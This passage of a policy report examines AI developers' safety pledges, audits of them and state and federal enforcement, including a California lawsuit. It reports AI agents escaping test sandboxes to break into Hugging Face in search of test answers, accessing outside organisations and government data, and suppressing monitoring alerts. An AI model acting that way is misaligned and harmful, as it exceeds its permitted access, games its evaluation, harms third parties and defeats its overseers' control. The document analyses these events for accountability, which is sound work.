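| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Attacking models to find flaws (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% | 6 |
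| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 5 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% | 10 |

The watermarking score is inflated because companies that make no audio or visual models got full marks for watermarking. That gave them 4 of the 30 points, or 13 percentage points of their total. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

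Companies scored lowest on model weight security, but the paper gives two averages for it, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The averages differ because the text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, while the detailed table gives it all three points. The 16 companies have 8 of a possible 48 points (17%) without Palantir's three, and 11 (23%) with them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators.

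### What a zero means

In total, the companies got 256 points and 224 zeros. A company could score zero without breaking a promise, because only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. For example, a company could guard its weights well, say nothing about it and score zero. It might have a good reason for its silence, since describing security measures can help an attacker. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and also point out that some signatories hardly develop models at all, so a promise to protect weights made little sense for them.

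The July 2023 version of the pledge covered only models more powerful than any then available, and the September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. The researchers scored each company's flagship model as of the end of 2024, so a company whose flagship was never that powerful could have had fewer duties than its score implies.

Points can also be too generous. The team gave credit for steps in the right direction even when a company was also doing something that undermined them. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The team also didn't check whether the companies' documents were true, though it rejected some of their claims. Salesforce, for example, got no point for citing its scheme for rewarding people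 who report security flaws, because it didn't specify that the scheme covered its AI systems.

The scores therefore measure disclosure as much as conduct, and companies that publish more score higher. Openness also makes a company's incident record look worse, so a developer could come first in this audit and also have the longest list of known incidents.

### Trackers of the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments were easier to check, at least at first, because anyone could see whether a company had published a safety framework by the February 2025 summit. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, released a tracker of the sixteen original signatories that month. It found that most of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise, but that many companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had addressed specific serious risks such as biological weapons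 and deceptive models.

Companies continued to publish frameworks after the deadline. By August 2025, twelve companies had published policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Since twenty companies had signed by then, at least eight still had not published one six months after the deadline.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks and found the commitments so vague that it was difficult to tell whether companies had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would score 54%, triple the median. Vague commitments make it harder for an attorney general to prove that a developer broke its own framework. A developer with a vague framework may therefore have fewer provable violations than one with a precise framework, even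 if it behaves worse.

### The AI Safety Index

The best-known ranking is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for action against catastrophic AI risk. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on a scale from 0 to 4.3, using evidence on 37 indicators collected up to 3 June. The reviewers could weight the indicators as they saw fit.

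| Company | White House study | Seoul tracker, February 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | Credited for addressing serious risks | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | Credited for addressing serious risks | C (2.28) |
| Google | 76.7% | Credited for addressing serious risks | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 66.7% | Named as falling short | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | Did not sign | Named as falling short | F (0.65) |
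| Mistral | Did not sign | Named as falling short | F (0.33) |

The other three companies in the Index are Chinese. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- and DeepSeek got an F.

These audits largely agree. The four companies in both the White House study and the Index rank in the same order, except that Anthropic and OpenAI swap places. But the audits aren't fully independent, because all of them rely heavily on what companies choose to publish. The Index also sends companies a survey, and the five that completed it took the top five places. The four that didn't respond, which Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) names as Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, took the bottom four. Perhaps safer companies are more willing to answer questions, or perhaps answering raises the grade, since participation in the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators.

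Companies' willingness to answer also depends on who is asking. Anthropic completed the Index's survey, but a separate index, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), had to gather its own information on Anthropic and five other companies.

A low grade in the Index is even weaker evidence of a broken promise than a low score in the White House study. The reviewers apply their own standard of good practice, which includes safety research, military work and support for regulation, whether or not a company has promised anything in those areas. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. Axios notes that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates who worry about advanced AI. The middle of the ranking also isn't very stable. Since the previous edition, Meta had risen from sixth place to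 fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh.

### Promises broken and promises changed

Individual cases are more useful for enforcement than grades. The Midas Project keeps a public record of companies that change or violate their safety policies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes four cases from that record, involving xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

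xAI's is the clearest, because its promise contained a number. In August 2025 the company published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answers that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts on its own, as coding models often do.

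The case against Google depends more on inference. Its framework promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher takes this to suggest that Deep Think had been running on an entirely new model. That is plausible, but a model can also score higher when it has more time to reason, so the higher score alone doesn't prove it.

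In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it couldn't meet certain safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the policy had put enormous pressure on the company to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he didn't think the company had made unreasonable calls as a result. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

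An auditor's verdict on such a company depends on which version of its promise the auditor uses. Anthropic abandoned a central commitment in the original text, but an auditor using the current text may find nothing to report. To satisfy California's SB 53, Anthropic also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. If this is the framework the law makes binding, Anthropic could break its Responsible Scaling Policy without violating its legal duty to follow its framework.

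### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The Midas Project goes further in its claim about OpenAI, alleging that the company broke the law. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the company's first to reach "high" risk for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI commits in that framework not to release a model rated high in any risk area until it has put safeguards in place.

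The dispute is about which safeguards the framework requires. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a model with a high cybersecurity rating must have safeguards to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

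OpenAI did add other safeguards. Its *Cyber Safety* says that the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those to steal credentials, and that automated monitors send high-risk traffic to a less capable model. But these measures mainly target people who misuse the model, whereas the allegation concerns a model that misbehaves on its own.

The allegation also draws on the system card, the safety report released with the model. In it, OpenAI said it was treating the model as high-risk and "activating the associated safeguards", although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Gallagher says OpenAI acknowledges on page 29 that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

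OpenAI replied that the framework requires the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify it. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that OpenAI's internal experts had confirmed this. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

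Several critics rejected this reading. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him, and the AI commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed. (Encode's founder is also on the AI Safety Index's panel, so the auditors and critics overlap somewhat.) The Midas Project added that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI says it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy. The Midas Project also argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release.

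That last argument is hard to answer because SB 53 makes it easy to amend a framework. A court would have to decide whether an explanation in a system card counts as an amendment. If the critics are right about the text, OpenAI probably didn't follow its framework, since it argues that the safeguards weren't required rather than that it applied them. If OpenAI is right, the case depends on how autonomous the model was, and the main evidence on that comes from OpenAI's own tests and experts.

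Good faith could help OpenAI defend against a charge that "activating the associated safeguards" was a misleading statement, but not against a charge that it failed to follow its framework. Nolan reports that penalties could reach millions of dollars, though a court would have to find several violations in a single release to impose that much.

The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including new ones on AI, but that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. No official has publicly found that OpenAI broke the law with this release.

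### How many shortfalls led to official action

None of these audits matches its findings with enforcement records, so a full count isn't possible from them. No one was responsible for enforcing the White House pledge, so the lack of an official response to a low score on it doesn't show whether there was favouritism.

Only two of the Midas Project's four cases, the February 2026 releases by OpenAI and Google, are possible violations of SB 53, and apparently no official has publicly acted on either. Of the other two, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 before SB 53 took effect, and Anthropic withdrew a voluntary promise, which SB 53 doesn't forbid. California did open an investigation involving xAI's Grok in January 2026, but it concerned nonconsensual sexual images, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

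California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over an attack that the company's AI agents carried out in July. The legal grounds are public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, which doesn't mention SB 53 or GPT-5.3-Codex. But California also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), so the state might still use the February release as evidence.

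There are only two cases, so the lack of any known action is very weak evidence of leniency. The attorney general may also be investigating one or both confidentially.

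## State attorneys general after the 2026 AI agent incidents

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is the first a state has filed over cyberattacks by AI agents, according to Reuters. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed or confirmed that models under test had entered outside systems without permission. These incidents are more alike than any other group of cases in the AI record, so they are the best available check on whether officials treat developers alike.

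### What happened at each developer

OpenAI's incident in July is the best documented. To measure accurately how well its models could hack, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models escaped their sandbox, a test environment with no open route to the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI says the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

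Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI took several more days to connect the attack to its own test, and announced the connection on 21 July. It could hardly have kept the attack quiet, since Hugging Face had already announced it. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted unexpectedly with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

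Anthropic announced on 30 July that three of its own models had breached three outside organisations during tests that the company had misconfigured, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. A milder case came in the spring, when an early Mythos model from Anthropic escaped from an isolated system and sent a message, as a researcher had dared it to do. KQED reports that the model then went further and built a route to the wider internet.

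When KQED covered the July attack, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures. Google and Meta later confirmed their own. Reuters says developers often disclosed such incidents weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. The list of known incidents therefore depends partly on which companies reported theirs and which companies outsiders examined.

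| Developer | What happened | Known scale | How it became known | Officials who acted | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face; others entered code repositories, websites and government databases | About 700 agents in the July attack; more than 80 losses of control in testing | Hugging Face announced the breach; OpenAI then said its models were responsible | 15 Republican attorneys general, Alabama, California; federal and European officials also made inquiries | None yet; California's suit is pending |
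| Anthropic | Models breached outside organisations during misconfigured tests | Three organisations in the July disclosure; a fourth incident in September | The company's own disclosure | California's attorney general said he was examining the company; the FTC included it in an industry-wide inquiry | No state had sued over agent attacks before 16 November |
| Google and Meta | Models under test entered outside systems without permission | Less documented | The companies disclosed or confirmed it, after the July attack | Possibly the FTC, whose inquiry extends to other AI companies | No state had sued over agent attacks before 16 November |

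### From a letter to a lawsuit

Republican attorneys general acted first. On 3 August Brenna Bird of Iowa and 14 colleagues, including those of Texas, Florida, Pennsylvania and Montana, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They told the company to preserve its records and make sure no employee suffered for reporting illegal or harmful activity, according to Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). They also told it to stop the tests that had led to the attack until it showed it could run them responsibly. They accused OpenAI of "unprecedented and alarming misconduct" and said it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, as quoted in MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).

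The letter put OpenAI on notice that it might face litigation, and a company that destroys relevant records after such a notice risks court penalties. But a letter can't force a company to stop testing, because that requires a court order.

Alabama went further on 24 August, when its attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed documents from OpenAI to find out whether the company had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). By early September, more than a dozen states had joined Alabama's probe, according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (Drecksler, 2026), which summarizes reporting by Politico.

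California's Rob Bonta, a Democrat, announced a formal investigation around the same time and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. A company spokesperson told CBS News that OpenAI looked forward to giving him information about the incident and its response. Bonta sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible.

Other states may follow. In late November, Legal 500 noted that thirteen new attorneys general will take office in January 2027, some of whom campaigned on issues such as AI safety.

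OpenAI was already fighting several states over harm to ChatGPT users. Florida sued the company and Altman personally on 1 June, before the Hugging Face attack, and in October a bipartisan group of eight states filed suits alleging that the chatbot had coached users to harm themselves or others. These cases don't belong in a comparison of agent incidents, but they may have made OpenAI an easier target, since some of the states that complained about the hack already had lawyers who knew the company, and a second investigation costs less than a first.

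### What California alleges

One of the two claims in Bonta's complaint is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that it allowed its agents to access other organisations' systems without authorisation.

The deception claim is an attempt to enforce a safety commitment through consumer law. According to CBS News, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and with constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had been escaping before July. These assurances are specific enough for a court to check. If OpenAI did promise constant oversight, it would struggle to explain an attack that ran for more than two days. OpenAI could reply that the assurances described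 other tests or a goal it was working towards.

The other claim is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs its value to society. OpenAI ran the July test to find out how dangerous its models were, which developers have promised to do since 2023. Much depends on whether the court weighs the harm against the value of capability testing in general or only against the value of testing without proper containment. OpenAI would have a stronger case under the first approach. A badly drawn ruling could encourage developers to test less.

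IBTimes UK reports that, besides the Hugging Face attack, the state's complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June and that agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK cautions that these are cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. They might include cases in which an agent escaped a sandbox and did nothing more.

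The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. Bonta's office said the attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg" and that it couldn't tell because the company hadn't answered "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. In the complaint, Bonta blames the uncertainty on OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", the Associated Press reports. OpenAI says it has worked extensively and transparently to understand the problem and has published technical and independent reports.

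Both accounts could be partly right. A company can publish long reports and give officials a total, yet refuse to answer questions about individual incidents. It may also have legal reasons to be cautious once officials have threatened to sue. A court may settle the dispute if the state has to show which questions OpenAI left unanswered.

Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI. The company supplied the count of more than 80, and Bonta also cites its October admission that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A rival might conclude that it should reveal less, which is the disclosure problem described earlier. But California also accuses OpenAI of hiding things, so the rival might equally conclude that partial disclosure got the company into trouble.

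No court has ruled on either claim.

### How large the penalty could be

California wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. It has named two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit) and OpenAI Group PBC (the company that the nonprofit controls). If each of the 80 losses of control counts as one violation by both, the maximum is

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

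The developer in the earlier example, with $20 billion in yearly revenue, takes in that much in less than 11 minutes. The complaint also lists 100 unnamed defendants, whom the state could identify later. Each of them would add at most $200,000 on the same count.

The true maximum could be far higher, because the Unfair Competition Law doesn't define a violation. California courts decide what to count case by case. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the state's Supreme Court held that the number of violations depends on how many people heard the false claims, not on how many false claims the sellers made. In a later case against the retailer Overstock over misleading price comparisons, the trial judge counted days and imposed about $6.8 million in penalties.

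The largest precedent concerns Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants. In 2020 a judge counted roughly 275,000 violations, based on how often the company had distributed misleading material, and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each. An appeals court later cut the total from about $344 million to $302 million.

The same conduct by OpenAI could therefore produce very different totals:

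| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each reported loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each automated action in that attack | 17,000 | $85 million |
| Each person misled (supposing there were a million) | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

The figure of 17,000 actions is Hugging Face's count, as reported by KQED. Courts would probably not count each action or agent as a violation, since they have usually counted victims, statements or days rather than the steps of a single act. For the unauthorised access claim, a judge might count the organisations that the agents entered, probably fewer than 80. The deception claim could produce a higher count. The state would argue that everyone who read OpenAI's assurances was a potential victim, and OpenAI would answer that very few customers read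 about its testing arrangements.

A judge who accepted a high count of violations could still keep the total down. The law requires a penalty for each violation but lets the judge set it anywhere up to $2,500, considering how serious, persistent and deliberate the conduct was and how much the defendant can afford. The constitutional ban on excessive fines also limits the total. A $5 billion penalty is therefore very unlikely, but it is also very unlikely that $400,000 is the most OpenAI can lose.

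Florida's suit over ChatGPT seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). That is four times California's figure, but the total depends much more on the number of violations than on the penalty for each.

California also wants OpenAI to return money it acquired through unfair competition and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which may cost the company more than the penalties. These amounts are difficult to calculate because OpenAI received no payment for attacking Hugging Face. The state might argue that poor monitoring of its tests saved OpenAI money or let it release products sooner.

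Bonta also wants an injunction requiring OpenAI to test and develop its models safely. If such an order delayed a major release by one week, it would cost the developer in the earlier example about $3.8 million, more than nine times the $400,000 penalty. An injunction would also bind the company after the case ended, and violating it would be contempt of court.

### SB 53 and the 2025 restructuring agreement

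Bonta's two claims don't rest on SB 53, California's law for frontier developers. Accounts of the complaint by Reuters, the Associated Press, CBS News and IBTimes UK don't mention it. SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a violation of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice.

SB 53's incident-reporting rules would have been of little use. KQED explains that the Hugging Face attack fell outside the law's narrow definition of a reportable incident, and that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

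A claim that OpenAI failed to follow its own safety framework looks more promising, since SB 53 requires frameworks to cover risks from models that a company uses only internally. To win, Bonta would have to find a specific commitment in the framework and show that OpenAI broke it. The maximum penalty for one violation would be $1 million, two and a half times the penalty for 80 violations under the narrow count above.

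The older law also suits Bonta because it allows an injunction as well as penalties, doesn't require proof that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, and lacks SB 53's good-faith defence. He had used the approach before. In May 2026 he sued the genetic testing company 23andMe over a data breach, alleging that it had advertised its commitment to security while ignoring warnings, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Sues 23andMe Over 2023 Breach of Millions’ Data* (2026).

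Bonta also has an agreement with OpenAI that no other frontier developer has signed. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its plan for a new for-profit structure. They used this leverage to press the company on safety. That September, after deaths that relatives linked to ChatGPT, they wrote to OpenAI that it and the industry were "not where they need to be" on safety, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). Bonta told the newspaper that OpenAI could decide how to make ChatGPT safer and that his office cared about the outcome.

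The two sides signed a memorandum of understanding in October 2025. Drecksler describes it as binding and says it requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The committee belongs to the nonprofit and can stop the company from releasing a model. The agreement also requires the for-profit company's directors to put OpenAI's mission ahead of shareholders' returns in decisions about safety and security.

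The July attack doesn't obviously violate these terms. A power to stop releases does little about a model that escapes during an internal test, before release. But the committee also oversees OpenAI's security practices, so Bonta could ask what the committee knew about the sandbox and whether it had reviewed the pre-release model that took part. If it hadn't, he might have a case under the agreement.

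The press accounts of the lawsuit don't mention such a claim. Bonta may have named the nonprofit as a defendant to reach the committee's work, or he may simply have sued the parent along with the company it controls. The Economic Security Project, a campaign group, reports that a coalition has asked him to check whether the nonprofit's governance and its adherence to the agreement provide independent oversight. He can therefore expect criticism if he takes no action on the agreement.

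### Whether California singled out OpenAI

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit "appears to single out" the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He is right that the problem is common and that California had treated OpenAI differently, since no state had sued another developer over such attacks by 16 November. Whether this was unfair depends on how similar the cases are.

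OpenAI's case is the most serious on the public evidence. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted for days, and the complaint also alleges that government data was involved and that OpenAI lost control of its agents dozens of other times. Anthropic's July disclosure covered three organisations. An official who had time for only one case and chose by seriousness would probably have picked OpenAI's, whatever he thought of the company.

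The numbers aren't quite comparable, though. OpenAI's total of more than 80 covers every loss of control in testing, while Anthropic's four are only the hacking incidents it disclosed. A full count at Anthropic might be much higher. Even if the totals were comparable, they would be weak evidence of favouritism. If every known incident had the same 1 in 80 chance of leading to a lawsuit, Anthropic would have a 95% chance of facing none.

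Timing also weakens the comparison. California sued 23andMe more than two years after the breach. At that pace, a suit over Anthropic's incidents wouldn't come until late 2028, so its absence in 2026 is little evidence of leniency. OpenAI could fairly ask why its own case took only four months. Either the continuing risk or the publicity may have made that case more urgent.

The influence of publicity is hard to separate from that of seriousness. The attack on Hugging Face received far more attention than an ordinary data breach, partly because a well-known victim announced it and OpenAI called it "unprecedented" and a "warning shot". It was also the gravest incident. Separating the two influences would require a serious incident that few people heard about, or a minor one that became famous. Anthropic's disclosures come closest to the first, but the press covered those too.

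The letter from the 15 Republicans gives OpenAI's complaint some support. They sent it to OpenAI alone four days after Anthropic's disclosure, though that left little time to rewrite a letter that 15 offices must approve. Lack of time is a weaker explanation for Alabama's subpoena, which came three weeks later and also concerned only OpenAI. In August 2025, by contrast, Bonta and 44 other attorneys general wrote to 12 companies at once, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, about chatbots' sexually inappropriate conversations with children, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*.

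California's inquiry was somewhat wider than its lawsuit. Bonta told a conference in September that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, TheWrap reports. That month he also joined a bipartisan letter that cited incidents at several companies and asked Congress to regulate large AI models. At the time of the subpoena, his office said it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The examination of Anthropic may still produce a result, or may already have produced one in private.

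Cooperation could also justify treating Anthropic and OpenAI differently if Anthropic answered the questions that OpenAI allegedly left unanswered, but there is no public evidence of whether it did. OpenAI did cooperate in some ways. It reported the 80 losses of control to the state and, according to Drecksler, helped with an outside review that found the intrusion was wider than the company had first disclosed. But an incomplete first account would also give an attorney general a reason to press harder.

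A Democrat in California and Republicans in 15 other states all pursued OpenAI, so their actions can't be explained simply as one party punishing its opponents' company. The Republicans acted even though President Trump opposes slowing AI development and has tried to block state laws on AI safety. State officials' interests can evidently differ from those of a federal government run by their own party.

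Bonta sued OpenAI even though he also had an economic reason to hold back. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an August study reported by the Los Angeles Times. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The suit shows that officials don't always spare companies they depend on, although Bonta might have acted sooner or asked for more if OpenAI had mattered less to the state.

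Favouritism towards Anthropic is still possible. Anthropic and OpenAI are both important to California's economy, but they have taken different positions on state regulation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, while OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom to let developers satisfy state rules through federal or European arrangements. Bonta favours state regulation, so he has more in common with Anthropic. This gives him a motive to treat the two companies differently, but there is no evidence that he acted on it.

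Bonta's history with OpenAI suggests another explanation. Less than a year before the attack, he had cleared the company's restructuring in return for promises on safety. An attack by its models made that decision look worse, and critics could blame him for it as they couldn't for an incident at Anthropic or Google, so he would have faced more backlash for doing nothing. The agreement had also given his staff a year of close dealings with the company. He could have started with OpenAI for these reasons without any wish to spare its rivals.

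The suit came 13 days after California voted for its attorney general on 3 November, so the filing couldn't win votes in that election. A political motive is still possible, because the investigation and the subpoena were public during the campaign, and an attorney general also has reasons to seek attention between elections.

Being singled out would be a weak legal defence even if OpenAI could show it. Under the US Supreme Court's ruling in *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a criminal defendant who claims selective prosecution must show that officials spared others in a similar position and that they chose the defendant for an improper reason, such as race. Choosing the most serious or best-known offender isn't improper. A company facing a civil suit would find this defence at least as hard to make.

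The seriousness and publicity of the incidents may be enough to explain why officials went to OpenAI first, but officials may also have been easier on its competitors. If California finishes examining Anthropic, the outcome should make it clearer whether they were. A suit over comparable conduct would weaken OpenAI's complaint. A decision to close the inquiry would support the complaint only if Bonta's office had found similarly serious violations and couldn't explain why it didn't pursue them.

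## The US federal government and the developers it deals with

Federal officials investigate AI developers, test their models, buy those models for the military and count on the developers to keep the United States ahead of China. Officials have a reason to go easy on a developer whose product they rely on, and they can stop buying from one they dislike.

The federal government treated Anthropic and xAI very differently in 2026. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and lost its military work, although nobody had shown that it had broken a promise. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, spent more than $250 million helping to elect President Trump in 2024. xAI's chatbot, Grok, was making sexualised images of women and children in the same month that the Pentagon announced it would put Grok on its networks.

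### The FTC's inquiry

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It is looking for unfair or deceptive acts, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). A practice can be unfair even if the company broke no promise, provided it causes consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

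The FTC opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the July attack on Hugging Face. If so, the disclosure can't have prompted the inquiry, though it may have led the FTC to pursue it more aggressively.

In October an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026)). Each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC is seeking records on safety incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. This suggests that it wants to compare what the companies did with what they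 told customers. It also plans to question senior executives. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone.

*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) also names METR, which is unexpected because METR sells no AI models. But it has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and investigated the July attack, so its records would be useful to the FTC whether or not it is under suspicion.

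By early December, the FTC had apparently accused nobody of breaking the law, and it is not publicly known to have subpoenaed Google, Meta or xAI. A source told Axios that demands to other AI companies would follow, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. OpenAI and Anthropic were reasonable places to start because they had disclosed the most serious agent incidents, though that explanation will look weaker if the other demands never arrive.

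The FTC is also less independent of the White House than it used to be. By law, no more than three of its five commissioners can come from one party. Trump dismissed the two Democrats in March 2025, leaving no commissioner from the other party to object publicly if the agency spared a company.

### The Facebook precedent

The FTC's largest penalty for broken promises shows how slowly this kind of enforcement works. In 2011 it charged Facebook with telling users that they could keep their information private and then repeatedly letting others see it. The settlement, which became final in 2012, carried no fine, but it barred Facebook for 20 years from misrepresenting its privacy practices.

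In March 2018, newspapers reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an app. The FTC confirmed an investigation nine days later. It alleged that Facebook had violated the 2012 order, partly by letting apps collect data about users' friends even when those friends had restricted who could see it. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue. The maximum penalty at the time was roughly $42,500 per violation, so $5 billion was the maximum for fewer than 120,000 violations, on a service with over two billion users.

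Even so, the commission split 3–2 along party lines. The two Democrats voted against the settlement because they thought it too lenient, particularly towards Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

The 2012 order had also required regular outside assessments. The accounting firm PwC carried them out and told the FTC in 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working. Journalists exposed the problem the following year. The 2019 order therefore added an independent privacy committee on Facebook's board and made executives certify compliance, with penalties for false certification.

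The FTC has announced no comparable order against OpenAI or Anthropic, so neither risks a fine like Facebook's for a first deception. But xAI bought the social network X in 2025, and X has been under a 20-year FTC order since 2022. X, then still called Twitter, paid $150 million that year for using people's security details to target advertising.

### The White House accord

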